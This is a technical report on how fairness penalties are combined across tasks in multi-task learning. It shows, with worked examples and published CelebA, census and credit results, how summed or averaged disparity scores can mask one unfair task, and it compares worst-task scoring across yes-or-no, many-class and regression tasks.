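# Summed and worst-task fairness penalties in multi-task learning

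## Multi-task models, group gaps and the summed penalty

A multi-task model is a machine-learning model that makes several predictions, called tasks, about the same input. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that reads electronic health records and predicts a patient's risk of death, length of stay, risk of sudden deterioration and likely conditions. A model can serve men better than women on one task and treat them alike on another, so making it fair requires deciding how to combine its unfairness across tasks. The usual method penalises or limits the sum of the unfairness on each task, while the main alternatives act on the worst task.

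### One encoder, several heads

The running example comes from CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one network to predict two of these attributes, "Attractive" and "Smiling".

The lower layers of that network form the shared encoder, which turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers. Two small task heads take this list as input. One outputs a probability of "attractive" and the other a probability of "smiling", and a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each probability into a yes or a no. The symbol θ_s stands for the encoder's parameters and θ_t for those of the head for task t. During training, an error on "smiling" changes the smiling head and the encoder but not the attractive head, so the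 tasks affect each other only through the encoder.

Engineers call this layout hard parameter sharing, and it is still the most common design, according to *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026). The heads vary in size. In *FairBranch* (2023), for example, each task has one layer of its own above the shared layers.

Training related tasks together lets them pool their data, which helps most where a task is hard or has few labelled examples. A shared encoder is also less likely to overfit one task, and one network needs less storage and compute than forty. The risk is negative transfer, which *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines as a loss of performance on some or all tasks when irrelevant or conflicting knowledge passes between them.

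### Rates and gaps

Group fairness compares error rates between groups of people, and errors are counted against labels assumed to be true. There is some reason to doubt those labels in CelebA. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) treats "Attractive" as the annotators' subjective judgment and "Male" as perceived sex, since outsiders assigned it from appearance. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a description of the annotators as 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. A "false positive" for attractiveness is therefore a prediction that differs from these annotators' judgment. Below, "women" and "men" refer to the two values of the "Male" label.

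The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the model marks as positive. If 100 women in a test set are smiling and the model marks 90 of them, the TPR for women is 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that the model wrongly marks as positive: 5 out of 100 unsmiling women gives 0.05. A gap is the absolute difference between two groups in such a rate. For the FPR it is

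|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)|,

where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true label and A the group.

Wang and colleagues measured error rates and gender gaps in false positive rate for the two CelebA tasks, first with a separate network for each task and then with the joint model. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Task | Error, separate | Error, joint | FPR gap, separate | FPR gap, joint |
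|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.2030 | 0.2035 | 0.2716 | 0.2846 |
| Smiling | 0.0784 | 0.0783 | 0.0145 | 0.0137 |

The gap on "attractive" is about twenty times the gap on "smiling". Among people the annotators had not marked as attractive, the joint model wrongly gave the label to about 28 more in every 100 of one gender than of the other. The separate network has nearly the same gap, so joint training is not the main cause. Joint training still widened the gap by 4.8 per cent while the error rate rose by only 0.2 per cent, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

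Large gaps also appear in tasks with higher stakes than predicting a beauty label. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports tests of 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. At one hospital, the FPR differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, it differed in 54, with a median of 6. None of the models showed a significant race difference in how well it ranked the images, and the gaps appeared only at the decision threshold the groups shared.

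Which gap matters depends on the fairness criterion, and most of this literature uses one of the following.

**Demographic parity** requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, whatever the true labels. A model that marks 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men as attractive has a gap of 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to this criterion. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ. In the CelebA training data used by Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022) in *Through a fair looking-glass*, 67.91 per cent of the images of women are labelled "Attractive", against 27.93 per cent of those of men. A model that reproduced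 every label would make no errors and still have a demographic parity gap of 0.40. Whether that counts against the criterion depends on how far one trusts the labels. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so the objection is weaker here than for loan defaults, the outcome Hardt and colleagues had in mind.

**Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates across groups. If the model finds 90 of 100 smiling women but only 80 of 100 smiling men, the gap is 0.10. Hardt and colleagues were thinking of benefits such as loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. Wang and colleagues also use the name when they require equal false positive rates as well, but this report uses the original meaning.

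**Equalized odds** requires the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) to match across groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example with TPRs of 0.7 and 0.4 and FPRs of 0.2 and 0.4, which fails because neither rate matches. A model with a TPR of 0.8 in both groups but FPRs of 0.1 and 0.3 would satisfy equal opportunity and still fail equalized odds. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but because the criterion is measured against the labels, it inherits any prejudice in them.

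Any of these criteria gives task t a disparity score ψ_t, a non-negative number that is zero when the groups are equal on that criterion. For the CelebA model, ψ_t could be the FPR gap. Tasks that predict a quantity or choose among many classes need other scores.

### From the loss to the penalty and the budget

Ordinary multi-task training pays no attention to groups. It minimises

Σ c_t L_t(θ_s, θ_t),

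where L_t is the loss of task t (its average prediction error, in a form that training can reduce step by step) and c_t is a non-negative weight. Equal weights, which amount to minimising the average loss, are the standard choice according to *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026). Wang and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.5 for the joint model in the table.

One way to bring in fairness is a penalty. Wang and colleagues write the baseline version as

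Σ w_t [L_t + λ_t F_t].

Here w_t is the task weight again, F_t is a fairness loss and λ_t sets how much the fairness loss counts relative to the prediction loss. With λ_t = 2, a cut of 0.01 in the fairness loss offsets a rise of 0.02 in the prediction loss. F_t replaces ψ_t because a counted rate is a poor training signal. It jumps when an example crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. *FairMT* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting the decisions. Multiplying out the brackets gives the fairness loss of task t a weight of w_t λ_t, so a developer who raises w_t to improve accuracy on that task also increases the penalty on its gap.

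The other way is a constraint. Single-task work usually sets a limit on the disparity score, and Hu and colleagues give the direct extension to many tasks as

minimise Σ c_t L_t subject to Σ ψ_t ≤ ε.

The number ε is the summed budget. It fixes the total disparity and leaves open how that total divides among the tasks.

The two forms are close relatives. The standard way to handle the constraint is to introduce a multiplier η ≥ 0 and work with

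Σ c_t L_t + η (Σ ψ_t − ε).

For any fixed η, the term ηε is constant and does not affect where the minimum lies, which leaves a penalty with weight η on every disparity score. A summed budget therefore corresponds to a penalty in which w_t λ_t is the same for all tasks. A tighter budget generally requires a larger η, and η is 0 when the model's total disparity is below the budget. Separate limits ψ_t ≤ δ_t would give each task its own multiplier, so the weights could differ.

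Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that in convex problems (roughly, those whose loss surface is a single bowl) the right multiplier, used as a fixed penalty weight, recovers the solution of the constrained problem. Neural networks are not convex, and in non-convex problems there may be no weight that recovers it. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x, and no weight c gives π/6, because the minimum is at x = π/2 for every c below 1, where sin x is 1, and at x = 0 for every c above 1, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its largest.

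Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier under the requirement that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75 per cent or more. A multiplier that adjusts itself during training reached the target at 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight. A more basic problem is that a weight has no unit, so an auditor can't check a model against "λ = 3" as they could against "an FPR gap of at most 0.05". Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better when there is no threshold to meet, only a preference for smaller gaps.

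In the cosine example, lowering cos x always raises sin x, so every value of x is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one. Similarly, neither of the two CelebA systems in the table dominates the other, because the joint model is slightly better on both "smiling" figures and slightly worse on both "attractive" figures.

Whether a model is Pareto optimal depends on which objectives are counted. A model with T tasks has 2T objectives, T errors and T disparity scores, and it can be Pareto optimal on the errors but poor on the disparity scores. Wang and colleagues checked this on UCI-Adult, a set of US census records, with one task that predicts income above $50,000 and another that predicts capital gains. They trained the model 10,000 times with different task weights and kept the runs that were Pareto optimal in the two error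 rates. Those runs were far from the best available trade-offs between the two FPR gaps, so tuning the weights c_t for accuracy does not remove the need for a fairness term.

### Fairness to groups and balance among tasks

A second body of work on multi-task learning also uses the word "fair", and it concerns something else. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, present a method named FairGrad. It addresses the fact that tasks often pull the encoder in different directions, so that the task with the largest gradient dominates each update. Ban and Ji borrow their remedy from communication networks, where an operator divides bandwidth among users. In FairGrad the tasks take the place of the users, and the resource is the update direction d. The share of task i is g_i·d, the rate at which its loss falls when the parameters move along d, where g_i is the gradient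 of that task's loss. FairGrad picks the direction that maximises

Σ (g_i·d)^(1−α) / (1−α).

The parameter α determines which notion of fairness applies. At α = 0, only the total decrease counts, so decreases of 0.09 and 0.01 on two tasks are preferred to 0.04 and 0.04. As α approaches infinity, only the smaller decrease counts, so the even split is preferred.

None of this involves groups of people. Ban and Ji also tested FairGrad on CelebA, but they used all 40 attributes as tasks, so "Male" is another label to predict and isn't used to define groups. Two tasks can learn at the same pace while one of them has an FPR gap of 0.28 between women and men. Researchers in both literatures talk about protecting the worst task, which can cause confusion. For Ban and Ji, that is the task whose loss falls most slowly, while in what follows it is the task with the largest disparity between groups.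 A method can pursue both aims at once. Hu and colleagues, for example, use one set of weights to balance the task losses and a separate multiplier to enforce the group constraint.

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) also use the name FairGrad, but for an unrelated method that does concern groups. It gives more weight during training to examples from disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues study individual fairness, the principle that similar inputs should get similar predictions, and apply it across tasks without comparing groups.

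## How a summed budget lets one task stay unfair

A summed budget, Σ ψ_t ≤ ε, limits only the total disparity, so one task can stay very unfair if the others are fair enough to keep the total within ε. Training tends to close the gaps it can close with the least loss of accuracy, which need not be the largest, rather than spread the disparity evenly across tasks. Developers can overlook the remaining unfairness because many of the scores they use to compare finished models are averages over tasks.

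### What the budget permits

Suppose a model has four tasks and a budget of 0.20. Both of these sets of disparity scores meet it exactly.

| Model | Scores on the four tasks | Sum | Largest score | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| Uneven | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.0292 |

If the scores are gaps in true positive rate, the uneven model misses 17 more of every 100 real positives in one group than in the other on its fourth task. Under the constraint, it is as acceptable as a model with a gap of 5 in 100 on every task.

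Because scores can't be negative, a summed budget Σ ψ_t ≤ ε also limits each task to ψ_t ≤ ε, but this limit is loose. A developer who would accept a gap of δ = 0.05 on any one task should also accept a model with a gap of 0.05 on all four, which requires ε = Tδ = 0.20, where T is the number of tasks. The budget then guarantees only that each task's gap is at most 0.20, four times what the developer wanted to allow. By volume, only about 9 per cent of the combinations of four scores that fit this budget keep every task at or below 0.05.

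The guarantee weakens with every task added. With 29 tasks, the number that Hu and colleagues train on CelebA, the same reasoning gives ε = 1.45. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so this budget does not limit the gap on any individual task.

Setting ε = δ makes the budget too strict. It keeps every task at or below 0.05, but it also requires the average score to be at most δ/T, which is 0.0125 for four tasks and 0.0017 for 29. In a group with 500 real positives, one person changes the true positive rate by 0.002, so the 29-task limit would require average gaps too small to measure in such a group. No value of ε allows every task to reach 0.05 while preventing any task from exceeding it.

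The two-task CelebA model from the previous section has false positive gaps of 0.2846 on "attractive" and 0.0137 on "smiling", which add up to 0.2983. A developer who tolerates a gap of 0.15 per task would set the summed budget at 0.30, and this model would meet it without any fairness treatment. The multiplier on the constraint would be zero, so the constraint would do nothing to reduce the "attractive" gap, even though that gap is almost twice the tolerance.

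Squaring the gaps before adding them reduces the masking. Hu and colleagues do this in their disparity scores, partly to stabilise the gradients. In the table, the even model has a sum of squares of 0.0100 and the uneven one 0.0292, so a budget of 0.0100 excludes the uneven model. The largest gap this budget allows on one task is √0.0100 = 0.10, which is twice the tolerance instead of four times. For T tasks with tolerance δ, the limit is δ√T instead of Tδ. With 29 tasks and the same tolerance, that still allows a gap of 0.27 on one task, about the size of the gap on "attractive".

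The plain sum is reasonable if a gap of a given size does the same harm on every task and harms add up. The two models in the table would then do equal harm. This seems hard to accept for the clinical models mentioned earlier, because a patient whose sudden deterioration the model fails to predict gains nothing from equal treatment on length of stay. The people who lose from a large gap on one task may also be different from the people who gain from small gaps on the others. The objection to summing therefore depends on a judgement about how these harms compare, as well as on arithmetic.

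### Which gaps training closes

The budget permits an uneven split, and training can arrive at one because closing some gaps lowers accuracy more than closing others does.

Suppose task t has a gap of d_t before any fairness treatment, and that reducing it to ψ_t costs

½ c_t (d_t − ψ_t)²

in accuracy. The first small reduction is almost free and each further one costs more. The number c_t sets how fast the cost rises. Let two tasks, A and B, both start with a gap of 0.20, with c = 1 for A and c = 5 for B. A penalty with weight λ = 0.15 on each score then gives the objective

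½ (0.20 − ψ_A)² + ½ · 5 (0.20 − ψ_B)² + 0.15 (ψ_A + ψ_B).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero:

−c_t (d_t − ψ_t) + λ = 0, so ψ_t = d_t − λ/c_t.

Task A therefore ends at 0.20 − 0.15/1 = 0.05, and task B at 0.20 − 0.15/5 = 0.17. Closing the gap by 0.01 lowers the penalty equally on either task, so training closes the gap on A, where this loses little accuracy, and stops when a further reduction would lose as much accuracy as one on B. A budget of 0.22 gives the same answer because the multiplier that enforces it is exactly 0.15. This split loses the least accuracy for a total gap of 0.22. It loses 0.0135, compared with 0.0243 if both tasks had gaps of 0.11.

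A large gap can survive even when c_t is the same for every task, because the reduction, λ/c_t, does not depend on the starting gap d_t. Suppose "attractive" and "smiling" start at their measured gaps and have the same c. A penalty just strong enough to take 0.0137 off each would erase the gap on "smiling" and leave "attractive" at 0.2709, less than 5 per cent below where it began. A stronger penalty would keep reducing the "attractive" gap, so strengthening it is enough to fix this case, whereas with tasks A and B it brings the gap on A to zero long before the gap on B is acceptable.

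Squaring the gaps also helps here. If the penalty is λψ_t² instead of λψ_t, a small reduction in a gap lowers the penalty more when the gap is larger, and the solution becomes ψ_t = c_t d_t / (c_t + 2λ). With λ set so that the gaps again sum to 0.22, task A ends at about 0.07 and task B at about 0.15. Task B still has the larger gap, but the difference between the tasks is smaller than with the unsquared penalty.

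A developer could also give the tasks different weights. Raising the weight on task B from 0.15 to 0.75 brings its gap down to 0.05 as well. The per-task penalty Σ w_t [L_t + λ_t F_t] allows this, so a sum with freely chosen weights can avoid the fault. But the weights are hard to find because nobody knows the costs c_t before training. Roy and Ntoutsi (2022) point out in *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning* that this penalty has 2T weights to tune and that the search can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. With 17 tasks, trying every combination of just three values for each of the 34 weights would take more than 10^16 training runs. Smarter searches need far fewer runs, but the problem is still hard.

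The example treats each task separately, but in real networks a shared encoder connects the tasks, so closing the fairness gap on one can widen it on another. *FairBranch* introduces the term "bias transfer" for cases where a task is less fair in the joint network than in a network of its own. The proposed cause is conflicting gradients, where a change to the shared layers that lowers one task's fairness loss raises the other's.

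A single shared parameter is enough to show the effect. Suppose the gradient with respect to that parameter is 0.3 for task A's fairness loss and −0.1 for task B's. The gradient of the sum is 0.2, so training lowers the parameter. For every unit it goes down, A's loss falls by 0.3 and B's rises by 0.1, so the sum improves while task B gets less fair. In the CelebA experiments of *FairBranch*, "Attractive" was one of the tasks with relatively few conflicts over accuracy and many over fairness. A developer who chose which tasks to train together by accuracy alone would consider it a good task to train with the others.

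### What an average hides

In 2021, when most fairness research dealt with one task at a time, Wang and colleagues published experiments on how joint training affects fairness gaps when nothing is done to reduce them. On CelebA, joint training widened the large gap on "attractive" and slightly narrowed the small one on "smiling". Each separate network had the same design as the joint one, minus the other task's head, so a difference in capacity does not explain the change.

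They repeated the comparison on UCI-Adult, the census data, again with gender as the sensitive attribute and 100 runs.

| Task | Error, separate | Error, joint | FPR gap, separate | FPR gap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.1659 | 0.1656 | 0.1200 | 0.1205 |
| Any capital gains | 0.1313 | 0.1299 | 0.0661 | 0.0738 |

Joint training made the predictions of capital gains slightly more accurate but widened the fairness gap on that task by 11.6 per cent. The average gap over the two tasks rose by only 4.4 per cent because the gap on income hardly changed. With ten more tasks like income, the average would have barely risen.

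Wang and colleagues recognised that a plain average can mislead, though their concern was scale. A task with a large gap dominates the average, and progress on a task with a small gap hardly registers. They therefore proposed the average relative fairness gap,

ARFG = (1/T) Σ gap_t / gap_t^S,

where gap_t is the false positive gap of the model on task t, and gap_t^S is the gap of a network trained on that task alone without fairness treatment. A value below 1 means that the gaps are smaller, on average and in relative terms, than those of the separate networks.

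Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with error rates. Two separate networks have errors of 0.40 and 0.04. One joint model cuts the larger error to 0.38, and another cuts the smaller one to 0.02. Both models have an average error of 0.21, but the relative average is 0.975 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Wang and colleagues consider the second result better if the tasks matter equally. That preference is reasonable for errors, but for fairness gaps it favors improving a task that was already nearly fair.

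The CelebA gaps make this plain. Start from the separate networks and remove only the gap on "smiling". Then

ARFG = ½ (0.2716/0.2716 + 0/0.0145) = 0.5,

so the score has halved while the gap on "attractive" is still 0.27. Halving the gap on "attractive" and leaving "smiling" alone would give 0.75, a worse score, although it removes more than nine times as much disparity.

The measured results have the same problem. Joint training increased the gap on "attractive" by 4.78 per cent (0.0130) and reduced the gap on "smiling" by 5.39 per cent (0.0008). The resulting ARFG is 0.997, which makes the joint model very slightly fairer than the separate networks by this score, even though the increase was much larger than the reduction in absolute terms. The plain average of the two gaps does better here, rising from 0.143 to 0.149, but it can hide a large relative change in a small gap. If the gap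 on "smiling" tripled, a fall of 0.029 on "attractive" would be enough to cancel the increase.

Along with this metric, Wang and colleagues proposed a training method, Multi-Task-Aware Fairness (MTA-F). An ordinary penalty on the false positive gap of "attractive" uses every photograph without that label and acts on both the task head and the encoder. MTA-F splits this penalty. The "attractive" head receives the fairness loss from photographs that are negative for "attractive" alone, which here show smiling people whom the annotators did not mark as attractive. The encoder receives the rest of the loss. Each head is meant to correct the unfairness specific to its task, and the encoder the unfairness that the tasks share. MTA-F changes where the penalty acts but still combines the tasks' fairness losses as a weighted sum.

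To test it, they trained each method 20,000 times with different weights. From the runs that were Pareto optimal in relative error and ARFG, they reported one from the middle of the range of relative errors. The data included UCI-Adult and a survey of US law students, where the two tasks were to predict whether a student passed the bar exam and whether they had high first-year grades.

| Data | Method | FPR gap, task 1 | FPR gap, task 2 | ARFG |
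|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | No fairness treatment | 0.0715 | 0.0091 | 0.3444 |
| UCI-Adult | Per-task penalty | 0.0186 | 0.0020 | 0.0871 |
| UCI-Adult | MTA-F | 0.0083 | 0.0016 | 0.0437 |
| Law students | No fairness treatment | 0.0503 | 0.0004 | 0.3497 |
| Law students | Per-task penalty | 0.0119 | 0.0006 | 0.1126 |
| Law students | MTA-F | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.0310 |

These results are evidence against the claim that a summed penalty always fails to reduce the worst task's unfairness. On both datasets, the ordinary per-task penalty removed about three quarters of the larger gap and raised that task's error by less than 0.3 percentage points. The earlier example predicts that a summed penalty works well when the larger gap is also the one that can be reduced with less added error. It also helped that Wang and colleagues varied each task's fairness weight separately, which is feasible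 with two tasks and thousands of runs, and that they picked the runs by their results on the test data. Because of that selection, the gaps probably look smaller than they would on new data.

A third dataset, the German Credit Data, seems to show the masking most clearly. It has records of 1,000 people, and the tasks are to predict whether a loan is good and whether its amount exceeds 2,000. Under the per-task penalty, the gap on good loans rose from 0.0150 to 0.0879, the gap on loan size fell from 0.0084 to 0.0069, and the ARFG improved from 0.1336 to 0.0999.

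However, these figures cannot all be right. ARFG divides each gap by a fixed positive baseline and takes the average. One gap rose and the other fell by 18 per cent, so ARFG could have fallen by at most 18 per cent, to about 0.110, but the reported value is 0.0999. If the ARFG values and the gaps for the other two methods are correct, the penalised model's gap on good loans should be about 0.011, which would be an improvement on the untreated model. The published paper and the preprint by Wang and colleagues give the same numbers, so comparing them doesn't resolve the conflict. The row is best left out of the argument, both because of this conflict and because the test set held only 200 people. In a group of 25 negatives, one person changes the false positive rate by 4 percentage points.

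### Results with more than two tasks

Summing is most worrying when there are many tasks, and two-task experiments provide little evidence about this case. Roy and Ntoutsi tested MTA-F on 17 CelebA attributes, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They scored each task by adding its true positive gap to its false positive gap. Most tasks had low scores under MTA-F, but "Narrow Eyes" remained at 0.175, which is the pattern we would expect from the cost example.

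It isn't a clean test of summing, though. MTA-F trains each head's fairness on examples that are negative for that task and positive for all the others. With 17 attributes, there may be hardly any such photographs, and Roy and Ntoutsi note that the set can be empty when there are many tasks. The heads may therefore have received almost no fairness training, which could also explain why a task stayed unfair. Roy and Ntoutsi were also using MTA-F as a competitor to their own method.

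Their results on US census data with five tasks show a different failure. They divided each task's unfairness score by that of a separate model trained for both accuracy and fairness, then averaged the ratios. The average was 3.52 for MTA-F and 2.38 for a joint network without any fairness treatment. MTA-F's scores were close together and mostly high. The untreated network had a better average, but its score for employment status was a high outlier. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the untreated network and miss its unfairness on that task.

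*FairBranch* contains a clearer example of an average that hides differences between tasks, again with 17 CelebA attributes and gender. Its method groups similar tasks into branches of the network and corrects conflicts between their fairness gradients. Compared with separate networks, it reduced the true positive gap by an average of 0.004, the best result of the seven methods compared. Yet a plot of the individual tasks shows that some became less fair. One task's gap could grow by 0.10 and the average reduction would still be 0.004 if the other 16 gaps each shrank by about 0.01.

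Averaging is still common. Ding and colleagues compare predictions across pairs of tasks and report the mean over all pairs. With four tasks there are six pairs, so an excess of 0.12 on one pair adds only 0.02 to the final score. Before averaging, they subtract a tolerance from each difference and count any negative result as zero. This partly fixes the problem, because a very small difference on one pair can no longer offset a large one on another. The same step would distinguish the two models at the start of this section. With a tolerance of 0.05, the even model has a total excess of zero and the uneven one has 0.12.

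This only works if every model in a comparison uses the same tolerance. Ding and colleagues show that when developers derive the tolerance from distances inside each model, a model can get a better score just by having larger internal distances. They recommend fixing one tolerance for each dataset.

Hu and colleagues made the general objection in December 2025 that adding or averaging disparity scores means "small disparities can mask severe ones". They also say that training may waste effort on tasks that are already fair, as happened with "smiling" in the example above, and that a sum doesn't account for differences in how hard the tasks are. Their aggregator puts most of the weight on the tasks with the largest scores.

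As evidence, they include a baseline that limits the average disparity. On 29 CelebA tasks, its equalized odds disparity between women and men was 17.8 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent for the same kind of multi-task training without a fairness constraint and 6.4 per cent for their full method. The full method also scores each task differently and balances the task losses in a new way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregator. Their main results give a single disparity figure for all 29 tasks, which doesn't show how unfair the worst task remained.

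## Scoring each task so that tasks can be compared

Mismatched units distort a sum of task scores, but they do more harm to a maximum, which ignores every score except the largest. Pires, Leduino and Berton report error gaps for two separate models in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Fairness in Machine Learning Regression*. One predicts house values in Boston neighbourhoods, and its mean absolute error differed by 0.96 thousand dollars between neighbourhoods with larger and smaller Black populations. The other predicts the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from voice recordings, and its error differed by 0.30 points between men and women. If one network made both predictions with these gaps, a maximum would pick house values, because 0.96 is larger than 0.30. Recording house values in millions of dollars would turn 0.96 into 0.00096, and the maximum would pick Parkinson's symptoms instead,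 although no prediction had changed.

### Yes-or-no tasks and the worst-served group

For yes-or-no tasks, Hu and colleagues start from soft rates, which average the predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions. A group's soft true positive rate is the average predicted probability for members whose true label is positive, and its soft false positive rate is the average for those whose true label is negative.

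Soft and counted rates can disagree. Suppose a model gives three smiling women probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for "smiling", and gives three smiling men 0.6 each. The soft rate is 0.70 for women and 0.60 for men, so it is lower for men. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels two of the three women and all three men as smiling, so the counted rate is lower for women. In their paper on *fairret*, a toolkit of fairness penalties, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) describe soft rates as only an approximate check on fairness criteria defined for yes-or-no decisions.

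Soft rates at least lie between 0 and 1 on every task. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes a linear alternative that replaces each decision with the classifier's raw output, where a positive output means yes. Doubling every output would double the gap without changing any decision, so these gaps are a poor basis for comparing tasks.

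Hu and colleagues measure each group's gap from the best-served group, which has the highest true positive rate or the lowest false positive rate. For equal opportunity, the disparity score is the largest squared gap in true positive rate. For equalized odds it is

ψ_t = ½ [max_g (TPR gap of g)² + max_g (FPR gap of g)²].

Averaging over the two rates can mask a large gap on one of them, as a sum over tasks can mask a large gap on one task, but to a lesser extent. Gaps of 0.05 on both rates give a score of 0.0025, and a gap of 0.07 on one rate with none on the other gives about the same score. A developer who wants to limit the gap on each rate separately needs a score for each.

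The worst-group reduction takes the maximum gap over groups. It can distinguish models with the same average gap once there are at least three groups. Suppose one model has true positive rates of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70, and another has 0.90, 0.79 and 0.79. The gaps from the best group are 0, 0.02 and 0.20 for the first model, and 0, 0.11 and 0.11 for the second. The average gap is 0.073 for both models, but the largest gap is 0.20 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

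Weighting the groups by size makes the average more misleading. If the three groups contain 60, 35 and 5 per cent of the real positives, the weighted average gap is 0.017 for the first model and 0.044 for the second. The first model now looks much fairer, even though it misses 30 of every 100 positives in the smallest group.

The reduction gives a model with rates of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 the same score as one with 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70, so raising the second group's rate doesn't improve the score while the third stays at 0.70. It also protects only the groups on the developer's list. As Buyl and colleagues point out, separate constraints on race and gender don't cover an intersection such as Black women.

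### Tasks with many classes

A task with several classes has no single true positive rate, so Hu and colleagues treat each class in turn as "positive" and all the others as "negative", then compute the same score as before. A network that sorts faces into seven expressions therefore gets seven scores.

They keep these scores separate so that a large gap on "fear" can't disappear into an average with "happiness". Their facial-behaviour benchmark therefore has 17 tasks by their count: seven expressions, eight facial muscle movements and two emotional dimensions that the model predicts as numbers. A sum would give expression recognition seven times the weight of a single muscle movement. A strict maximum avoids this weighting, but seven noisy scores are more likely than one to produce the largest value by chance. A developer who wants one score for expression recognition can take the largest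 of the seven before comparing it with the other tasks.

Even then, scores for yes-or-no and many-class tasks are not quite comparable. Suppose the model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.70 in one group and 0.58 in another, whatever the true class. On a yes-or-no task, the false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.42, so the true and false positive rates both differ by 0.12 between groups, and the equalized odds score is 0.0144. With seven classes, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the six wrong answers, the false positive rate for each class is 0.05 in one group and 0.07 in the other, and the score is ½ (0.12² + 0.02²) = 0.0074. The model does equally badly on the second group in both tasks, but the seven-class task gets about half the score.

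### Numerical predictions and the claim about equal errors

For regression tasks, which predict a quantity, Hu and colleagues compare the average error in each group. The score is

ψ_t = max_g (Err_g − min_h Err_h)²,

where Err_g is the mean absolute error or the mean squared error of group g, and the minimum is the error of the best-served group.

The choice of error measure greatly affects a task's score. For the house-value model, Pires and colleagues report a gap of 0.96 in mean absolute error and 13.76 in root mean squared error. The second figure is probably a mean squared error, because the model's overall value of 11.45 is very high for a root mean squared error when its mean absolute error is only 2.11. The formula squares each gap, so the same predictions would score about 0.9 with the first measure and 189 with the second.

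Another definition of fairness in regression compares the groups' distributions of predictions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) gap, which is the largest difference, over all possible cut-offs, between the shares of each group with predictions at or below the cut-off. A second compares the groups' average predictions among people whose true values are on the same side of a threshold. A third sorts the predictions into bins and compares the groups' true and false positive rates. Hu and colleagues argue that their score serves all three definitions, because shrinking the error gaps between groups also makes the groups' predictions more similar.

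A small counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose two groups of patients each have true severity scores of 20, 22 and 24. The model predicts 25, 27 and 29 for the first group, always 5 too high, and 15, 17 and 19 for the second, always 5 too low.

| Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Mean prediction | 27 | 17 | 10 |
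| Share predicted at or below 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The disparity score is 0, but the KS gap is 1, its maximum. The predictions don't meet the other definitions either. If a hospital treats patients with a predicted score of at least 22, it will treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) defines separate measures for the difference in mean predictions, which is 10 here, and the difference in mean squared errors, which is 0.

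A weaker version of the claim is true. If two groups have the same average true value, their average predictions can differ by at most the sum of the groups' mean absolute errors, which is 5 + 5 = 10 in the example. The average predictions must therefore be close when both errors are small, but they can be far apart when the errors are equal and large.

When two groups have different true averages, keeping errors small can conflict with making the groups' average predictions equal, just as accuracy conflicts with demographic parity on yes-or-no tasks. If the true averages differ by 10, equal average predictions force the two groups' mean absolute errors to add up to at least 10. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) studies this kind of conflict and treats demographic parity as separate from parity of accuracy.

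The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that reducing error gaps may still help in practice. When they predicted the toxicity of online comments, with groups defined by race, the KS gap was 42.7 per cent for a multi-task method without a fairness constraint and 23.9 per cent for theirs. Their method differs in other ways too, so the error score may not explain all of the improvement, and a gap of 23.9 per cent is still large. A developer who needs similar predictions across groups should score the difference in predictions directly. The KS gap is convenient for this because it always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the prediction's units.

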